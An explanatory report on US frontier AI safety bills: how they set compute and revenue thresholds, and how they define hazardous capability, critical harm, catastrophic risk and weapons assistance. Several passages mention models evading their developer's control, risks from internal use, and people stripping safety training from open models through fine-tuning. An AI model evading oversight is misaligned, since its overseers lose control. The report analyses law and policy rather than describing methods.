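# Hazardous-capability definitions and reasonable-assurance duties in frontier AI safety bills

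## What frontier AI safety bills are and which developers they cover

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed laws that would require the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models to guard against a few very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's legislature passed the first prominent one, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, and members of Congress have proposed several federal versions.

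"Frontier" loosely means the leading edge of what AI can do, but the laws define it by the amount of computation used in training. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law California enacted a year after the veto, contains the definition that most later texts repeat. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is one that has learned from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and adapts to many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold applies to the total over the whole of training. A data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 at full capacity.

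Frontier AI safety bills focus on catastrophic risks and mostly leave ordinary harms, such as fraud and biased hiring decisions, to other laws. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that without careful development, advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A law about a few extreme dangers can serve both aims by covering only the few companies whose models might plausibly cause them. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found much the same list of risks in every US state bill it examined. All of the bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)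 weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model itself.

Most of these bills have the same five parts: a class of covered models, a defined danger, a duty, a means of checking and a penalty. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The danger it defines is "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the bill lists. Its main duty is for large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce that risk. As a check, developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53*, the state attorney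 general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in court.

### Capability, harm and risk

Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid. That is a capability, whether or not anyone uses it. If an attacker uses the model to cut off a city's power in winter and people die, the deaths are the harm. The risk is how likely such deaths are and how many there might be, given who can access the model and what safeguards surround it. The same capability may carry little risk while the model stays in a secure laboratory and a great deal once anyone can download it.

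Drafters based the first version of SB 1047 on the term "hazardous capability" and the final version on "critical harm". SB 53 and its successors use "catastrophic risk".

### Duties to disclose, to take care and to obtain approval

Frontier AI bills differ mainly in who decides whether a model is safe enough. Their approaches resemble three ways a city could regulate restaurant kitchens. The city could require each restaurant to post its hygiene procedures, hold restaurants responsible for careless cooking whatever their posted procedures say, or forbid a restaurant to open until an inspector has passed its kitchen.

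Under a duty to disclose, the developer makes the decisions but must publish some of its reasoning. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. A developer releasing a frontier model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The law goes beyond disclosure by also requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, though the developer chooses most of the framework's contents.

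A duty to take care lets a court judge whether a developer was careful enough. The version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. A developer could violate either rule even if it published everything it knew.

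None of the three enacted state laws requires developers to obtain government approval before releasing a model. New York's law resembles an approval requirement in form only. Under the amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the regulator does not have to assess the model. The closest proposal to an approval requirement is a draft that US senators were negotiating in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government would be able to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As reported, this is a veto rather than a licence, because a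 release would go ahead unless officials intervened.

### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 dates from 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). California's legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley (2024), he cited concerns about which models it covered. Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025. Wiener also proposed a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

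New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates its enactment to 19 December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended act, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two laws, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an outside auditor each year until 2028.

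On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft is called the Great American AI Act (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In July, Obernolte followed it with the much shorter FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The Senate draft that would create a power to block releases came to light in September, when John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not published any text. The latest proposal, dated 19 November, is an outline for another bipartisan House bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,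 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Who is covered

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. American drafters have mostly kept it but have disagreed about what to add to it.

| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost; also covered models that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost over $10 million | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes such a model |
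| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost; also models distilled from these for over $5 million | Those with over $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
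| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

An earlier version of SB 1047 had no cost test. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered models above 10^26 operations and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. The second criterion would have covered efficient models, but it would have required some guesswork about which models counted. The final bill dropped that criterion and covered only models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, with cost based on average cloud-computing prices when training began. This combination would have covered fewer models as prices fell. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the two thresholds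 coincide, because 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations and stay outside the law.

The three state laws in force or on the way have no training-cost test. They look at the company's revenue, including that of its affiliates, so a small subsidiary of a large technology group still counts as "large". SB 53 also covers frontier developers below the $500 million line, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above it. These smaller developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They are exempt from the safety framework and the risk summaries. In New York they are also exempt from the act's main civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

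A revenue line has an obvious gap: a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells much of anything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly closes it by looking at spending on AI development as well. Its lower revenue figure, $50 million over three years, works out at about $17 million a year, which a well-funded start-up could pass long before it reached California's line. Yet a developer must meet both tests, so a company that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would still not be "large". The bill reserves its most demanding requirement, an assessment by a licensed outside body, for the "very large" tier. (The July text also prints the computing threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, which is 260 operations and plainly a slip.)

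According to Stan, the Senate draft would instead cover whichever models are the most capable. Among American companies, Reuters took that to mean Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The drafters have not publicly said how they would measure capability.

### What a compute threshold catches and misses

Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because it is practical to use. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year and sets out what a good definition should do. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A count of training operations does well on the first two criteria. A developer plans its computing budget in advance but learns what a model can do only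 by building and testing it.

It is harder for outsiders to verify which developers are covered. CSIS cites a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes from this that the state laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. But the tracker relies on estimates, and the true number is probably higher. A month later, Tech Times described the June federal draft as also requiring audits of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The count is more useful for comparing thresholds than for identifying covered developers. The European Union applies its strictest duties from 10^25 operations, which by the same estimates covers about eighteen models, compared with three under the American threshold.

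The threshold also misses some kinds of model. A model trained only on biological data could fall outside it, however much computing its training used, because it would not be a general-purpose foundation model. Another could match last year's frontier with a fraction of the computing, thanks to better training methods. The total also excludes the computing a developer uses to run the model after training, which can improve its capabilities too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". California's legislators later found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

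New York's original RAISE Act covered models that cost more than $5 million to make by distillation, which means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 with a purported training cost of only $6 million. But the clause covered only models distilled from one above the frontier threshold, so it would have missed a cheap, powerful model made by any other method. The 2026 amendments removed the clause.

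Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, raises the worry that the law might cover too many developers. The current state laws add the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run, and Cooley advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether they have become frontier developers themselves. A small firm that lightly adjusts someone else's model is probably not covered, because the California and New York definitions apply to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold, which most naturally means that person's own computing. SB 1047 was clearer because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuners.

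Any fixed threshold will become outdated, and the texts differ on who may change it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's AI Office can designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds, but lowering them would take a new act of Congress. The act nonetheless tells the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason one might want to lower the thresholds.

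## Whether to define a capability, a harm or a risk

After settling which models to cover, a drafter must decide how to define the danger. California's legislators moved from capability to harm and then to risk in under two years. The choice affects what somebody has to prove, and how early. Under the first wording, the developer of a model that can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software had extra duties as soon as tests showed that ability. Under the later wordings, the developer could argue that its safeguards and restricted access made a deadly blackout unlikely.

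### "Hazardous capability" in the first SB 1047

The text that Wiener introduced in February 2024, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), built its definition of "hazardous capability" from four elements:

- "the capability of a covered model": a fact about the model, whether or not anyone has ever exploited it.
- "to be used to enable": the model need not act by itself, because helping a person is enough.
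- "any of the following harms": a short list of mass-casualty weapons, very costly cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and threats of comparable severity.
- "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model": help that people could easily get elsewhere does not count.

Under a further clause, a capability counted even if it "would not manifest but for" fine-tuning and other modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a copy of the model can often undo that training. The bill defined post-training modification broadly enough to include removing safeguards, giving the model tools or new data, and combining it with other software.

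Measuring what experts can make a model do makes sense if anyone can download the model, because the safeguards will not last. It overstates the danger if the model stays on the company's servers and outsiders can only send it questions. The definition treated both cases alike. It also put no limit on the experts' time, money or computing power, so a developer whose testers found nothing in a month could not rule out that a better-funded team would find something in a year.

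A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one, after allowing for later modifications and "a reasonable margin for safety". The bill did not set the size of that margin. Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on some test, and experts think the danger begins at 70. A model that scores 63 after expert fine-tuning would pass with a margin of five points but not with a margin of ten. The developer would have chosen the margin, but it would have had to explain the choice in a written protocol and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

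Real tests would have been harder to interpret than this example suggests. The definition measured capability partly by the size of the harm, but a laboratory test measures success at tasks. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill's damage threshold for cyberattacks would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. A tester can find out whether a model breaks into a simulated control system, but estimating the cost of the same attack on a real one requires further assumptions.

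### Judging a model before it exists

The capability form applied even before training, when the developer had to decide whether it could already make the safety determination. The developer could make it for any model that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one already known to be harmless. Otherwise, a developer that could not make the determination had to put security measures, a shutdown mechanism and a written protocol in place before training began. It then tested the finished model, and if it found no hazardous capability, most of the remaining duties no longer applied. If it did find one, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

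A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22". The coalition argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had established that it was safe. The Senate committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to determine *whether* it could establish that the model was safe, and the committee expected that most could not. Those developers would take the precautions and go ahead with training.

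The bill's text shows that the committee was right about that duty. But another clause barred developers from starting training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* says this clause makes less sense than the others, because a developer can test a model only after training it. Wiener's own explanation of the computing threshold points to the same difficulty. He told the Senate committee that computing power predicts a model's average performance fairly well but its performance on any individual task less well. A hazardous capability usually involves a few particular tasks, so it is harder to predict from computing power before training.

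Wiener softened the rule for honest mistakes. Under the California Legislature's April 2024 text of the same act, a developer that wrongly declared its model safe in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions.

The safety determination, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption", was dropped that summer. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument with approval and proposed abolishing the exemption. It reasoned that if models above a certain size are inherently risky, all their developers should carry out basic risk assessments. The change burdened developers of large but harmless models. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption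 had been an excellent guard against false positives, because a developer whose model lagged behind others known to be safe only had to point that out. Without it, screening depended entirely on the size and cost thresholds.

### Whether every general model has a hazardous capability

Some critics thought no definition of this kind could work for a general-purpose tool. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, since the same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that holding motor makers liable for every harmful use might prevent some bombs but would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines. Ng wanted regulators to judge applications instead of the underlying technology. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, made the same argument about word processors,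 calculators and web browsers. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused".

Wiener answered in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024) that the bill was about marginal risk, meaning dangers well beyond those people could already create with tools like Google, and that developers had to reduce those dangers, not eliminate them. He wrote that a developer whose tests showed no sign of an extremely hazardous capability was "in the clear". The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, added that existing models did not have these capabilities and that developers could release even the largest models openly after testing them. In Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a supporter of the bill claimed to be able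 to give reasonable assurance "right now" that all publicly available models lacked these capabilities.

The sponsors' reply reads the definition correctly. A terrorist could write a plan on a word processor, but writing it by hand would be about as easy, so the software would fail the "significantly more difficult" test. Ng's argument about safeguards is harder to answer. He pointed out that there was no known defence against people fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training, and that users regularly tricked closed models into giving harmful answers. If an open model met the definition, its developer might have no way to comply except by keeping it off the internet. Supporters could accept that result for a truly dangerous model, but it would have been a real restriction on open release.

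The claim that no model had these capabilities is also dated. According to a 2026 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. That threshold differs from the one in SB 1047, but a developer with such a model could hardly rely on tests showing no hazardous capability, and would have to show that its safeguards worked.

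### The change to "critical harm"

In the first version of SB 1047, a "critical harm" was any harm on the hazardous-capability list, and the text alternated between the two terms. The June amendments deleted "hazardous capability", moved its list into the definition of "critical harm", and rewrote the duties around the risk of a model causing or enabling such a harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented this mainly as a simplification. The amendments also replaced the "significantly more difficult" comparison. The committee thought that because a robot's maker could just as easily have picked up a knife, the comparison could excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree.

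The final text still required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm. But it required a testing procedure that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate", whereas the original text had counted any capability that outside experts could draw out of the model. The developer still had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, so it could not assume that its safeguards would hold.

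The wording of the release rule also changed in ways that would have mattered in court. The February version required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone "may be able to use" its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The Assembly committee worried that "refrain" arguably meant only trying one's best, so it wrote a flat prohibition on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" such a harm. The version the California Legislature passed in August changed "can" to "will" and "enable" to "materially enable". A skilled attacker might be *able* to black out a city with the grid model, but whether anyone *will* depends on who has access to the model, how well the grid's owners defend the grid and what the attackers want. The final rule therefore required a judgement of risk, even though the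 defined term was a harm.

To show a breach, the attorney general would not have had to wait for a disaster. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a violation in itself, and the duty to have safety measures and a written protocol applied before training. The main civil penalty came later. It was available only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. (Wiener described the bill more narrowly still in July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to a startup accelerator and a venture capital firm. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed the developer's failure, which leaves out the imminent threat.)

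The weakness of tying enforcement to harm is that enforcement comes late. A developer that skipped its tests but happened to cause no harm would not owe the main penalty. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, and the August text did not expressly limit that remedy to cases of harm or imminent danger, but someone would first have to find out that the developer had skipped the tests. Waiting does improve the evidence. After an attack, investigators can examine what the model contributed, whereas a tester beforehand has to imagine every plausible attacker.

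### Copies and modified models

Most dangerous uses of an open model would involve a copy that someone else has changed, so SB 1047 also had to assign responsibility for such copies. The first version defined a "derivative model" as any modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. The term excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. The main duties fell on the developer of the original model.

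The bill set no limit on how much a second company could retrain a model before the result stopped counting as a derivative, so the original developer might have been responsible for capabilities that the second company had spent heavily to add. The Assembly committee also noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto other machines and call the copy an exempt derivative. The June amendments closed that gap by making developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives".

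It was harder to settle how much fine-tuning should make whoever did it responsible for the resulting model. An earlier amendment had set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model. The committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the smallest training run the bill covered.

The committee doubted its own solution. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads). OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training data. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a new hazardous capability, but the original developer would have had to account for a huge range of possible changes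 before responsibility passed to anyone else.

The final text added a cost test to the definition of a "covered model derivative". A fine-tuned copy counted if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost over $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheap fine-tuning, including the kind that removes safeguards. It was probably a drafting error, since the same cost test makes sense in the separate definition of a new covered model. The developer's protocol still had to address the risks of fine-tuning, whatever it cost.

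Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned Wiener in an August 2024 letter that companies would stop releasing open models, which smaller firms rely on, if they were liable for other people's misuse. Wiener had already argued in July that anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer under existing law, and that SB 1047's liability was much narrower. This was a fair answer to the claim that the bill invented liability for developers, but it did not settle the concern about open models, because SB 1047 also prohibited some releases outright, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

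### From "dangerous capability" to "catastrophic risk"

Wiener's later bill, SB 53, brought back the capability definition but gave it a smaller role. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, set out two definitions, the second of which uses the first. A "dangerous capability" was a model's capacity to do any of four things, such as giving expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon or evading its developer's control. A "catastrophic risk" was a foreseeable and material risk of mass death, injury or damage from an event "involving a dangerous capability".

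The July draft of SB 53 was tidier than SB 1047, the 2024 bill. SB 1047 had included the size of the harm in the definition of the capability, so a tester had to estimate both at once. The July draft set no minimum size for the capability. Assisting in any cyberattack qualified, however minor, and the outer definition set the number of victims. A tester could have assessed the capability without estimating damage in dollars.

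By September the inner definition had been merged into the outer one. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the merger among changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The event now had to involve a frontier model "doing" one of the listed things, whereas the July draft had referred to its "capacity" to do them. The merger also narrowed some items on the list, including cyberattacks. This wording matters because SB 53 became the model for New York and Illinois.

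A risk must be "foreseeable", so a developer does not have to plan for dangers that nobody in its position could have anticipated. SB 53 does not define the word, but courts often use it in negligence cases, where they generally ask what a reasonable person would have expected. In AI, those expectations change quickly as researchers publish test results. An attack that seemed implausible in 2024 may be foreseeable once researchers show that a model can carry it out.

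The risk must also be "material", which excludes trivial or remote possibilities but sets no probability threshold. A 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both average ten deaths. Both outcomes are severe enough to meet the definition, but it is unclear whether either probability is high enough to be material. Developers also can't estimate the probability from past AI catastrophes the way insurers can from past house fires, so two careful companies could honestly reach estimates for the same model that differ by a factor of 100.

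"Materially contribute" concerns causation rather than probability. The model's part in causing the deaths must be more than trivial, but the model does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. If an attacker uses a frontier model only to translate a manual, the translation is probably not a material contribution if any other translator would have done as well. The definition also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

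The contribution can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage matters because someone could steal a model that the developer never meant to release. Use includes the developer's internal work, and a large developer's framework must address the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. A rule that applied only at release would cover neither stored models nor internal use. Deployment means making the model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so it covers open release.

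SB 53 has no separate category for derivative models. A developer that deploys a "substantially modified" version of its own model must publish a new report, and a large developer's framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. Only the bill's general wording covers modifications by outsiders. If it is foreseeable that someone will strip the safeguards from an open model, the original developer's deployment could still count as materially contributing to the resulting harm. But unlike the first version of SB 1047, SB 53 does not direct the developer to test for this.

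Vague probabilities would be a serious problem in a law that banned risky releases, since the attorney general would have to prove that the risk was too high. They matter less in SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. The July draft would have required a developer to explain its reasoning if it went ahead with a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk. The September version required only summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

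The definition matters when the attorney general accuses a developer of making a false statement about catastrophic risk, although statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. It also affects incident reports, because developers must report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen falls outside this category. Other categories, such as loss of control causing death or injury, would cover some of those disasters.

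SB 53 still addressed capabilities, but the legislature no longer defined the dangerous ones itself and left that to the companies. In July the committee proposed that developers set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. The September version of the bill required each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

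## How the bills describe weapons assistance and other dangers

SB 53 defines which dangers count as catastrophic risks but lets a large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law covers three kinds of danger: a model helping someone make or release a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A disaster that happens in any other way is not a catastrophic risk under the law, regardless of the number of deaths. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the full definition, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats the list almost word for word.

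The list of dangers differs between bills. One of the shortest is in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

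| Law or bill | Weapons | Cyberattack | Other crimes by the model | Evading control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Not listed |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Only as a crime by the model | The same crimes, with no meaningful human intervention | Not listed |
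| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Only with no meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Listed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Assistance "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | As in SB 53 | Listed |
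| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 (blocking power, as reported) | Biological weapons only | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

### How much the model must help with a weapon

Almost any source of knowledge could help a weapon-maker a little, so a drafter has to decide how much help is too much. The New York State Senate's original RAISE Act relied on the word "materially" to set that threshold. The weapons part of its definition applied when a large developer's use, storage or release of a model had "caused or materially enabled" mass death or damage through a CBRN weapon. This part did not compare the model with other sources, so a developer whose model had repeated a library book would have had to argue that this help was not material.

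The other texts each set a different baseline. The first version of SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, covered mass casualties only if causing them would be "significantly more difficult" without any of the models the bill covered. This test compares how difficult the whole attack would be with and without the model, not just how difficult it would be to answer the question the model answered.

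How much good advice helps an attacker depends heavily on where the attacker was stuck. In a hypothetical attack with four stages, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of completing each stage would succeed about 6 percent of the time. If a model raised the chance at one stage to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise to about 11 percent. But if the attacker had only a 1 percent chance at one stage and 50 percent at the others, a model that raised the 1 percent to 50 percent would increase the overall chance from about 0.1 percent to 6 percent, or fiftyfold.

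Whether a model enables the harm also depends on who the attacker is, which the bill did not specify. A specialist may need no help with a stage that would stop a beginner. Because the definition covered a capability "to be used to enable" the harm, a model that could help one realistic kind of attacker probably met it, but the developer would still have had to decide which kinds to consider.

SB 53's baseline is "expert-level assistance", which compares the model with a human expert instead of with the attacker's other options. A developer can test for this fairly directly by comparing its model's answers with those of specialists. But the law does not define "expert", and a model might match a newly qualified biologist while falling well short of someone who had worked in a weapons programme. The test could also miss help that matters, because months of advice at the level of a good undergraduate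 might get a beginner past a difficult stage.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act covers "assistance that is not publicly available". The Act sets no minimum quality for this assistance, so even modest help counts if people cannot get it elsewhere. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft had stayed closer to the states' approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the states' definitions.

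Under the FRONTIER wording, help that a rival's chatbot already gives to anyone who asks is arguably publicly available, so the first company to release a dangerous model would excuse all the others. It might even excuse itself, since its own model's help would be public from the day of release. A court would probably reject that reading, because the bill's separate exclusion for public information does not count anything that comes from a foundation model. The drafters could settle the matter by adding the same words to the weapons route. SB 1047 partly avoided the problem by leaving rival models above the size threshold out of its baseline for comparison, though smaller ones stayed in.

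Each bill's baseline calls for different evidence. SB 1047's baseline would have required something like an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who don't. SB 53's requires a comparison with experts, and the FRONTIER Act's requires a search of what is already public.

### One answer under each test

A frontier model might give a beginner a clear, personalised plan for making a biological weapon. The plan could save the beginner years of study even if every fact in it is already in print, because the facts are scattered across a dozen specialist articles and nobody has published them together. This example assumes that a mass-casualty attack is a realistic result, so only the wording of the weapons route is in dispute.

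Under the first version of SB 1047, the state would cite those years of study to argue that the attack would be harder without the model. The developer would reply that the model makes the attack only slightly easier, because carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one. Which side is right would depend on whether the beginner, without the model, would have failed at planning the attack or at carrying it out.

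Under the version that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, the test was instead whether the model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. That version excluded information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find in public sources without using a covered model. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers information from a dozen articles that an ordinary person can order from a library, but the state would probably have the better argument, because an ordinary person would not know which articles to order.

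Under SB 53, a plan that combines a dozen specialist sources and adapts them to one person's situation is roughly what someone would consult an expert for. The developer's best defence would be the exclusion for information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. The exclusion applies if "information" means each separate fact, but not if it means the plan as a whole. The second reading seems more natural, because the phrase about form would add little if only the facts mattered, and a dozen specialist articles are not similar in form to one plan for a beginner.

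The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion, so the same argument would apply. The government would also have to show that the *assistance* was not publicly available. It could reply that although the facts were public, nobody was publicly offering to select, combine and explain them.

The scattered-facts plan therefore probably counts under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, although neither text settles the matter. Other answers might meet only one bill's test. A single unpublished fact could meet the FRONTIER Act's test but would hardly amount to expert-level assistance, as SB 53 requires. Patient tutoring from a standard textbook might meet only SB 53's test, because the teaching could be as good as an expert's, but the model's developer could argue that textbooks and tutors are both publicly available.

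### Public information and the other exclusions

The exclusion for public information protects developers from liability for knowledge available in any library. SB 1047's version depended on who could find the information. SB 53's version depends on the form of the information and drops the words "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person", so it might cover a model that repeats a ready-made plan from an obscure website to anyone who asks. The exclusion could also apply if somebody posted a chatbot's dangerous answer online, because the source would then be a website. The law also does not set a date for comparing a model's output with public sources. A developer might correctly treat a document as public when it assesses its model, but the document could disappear a year later.

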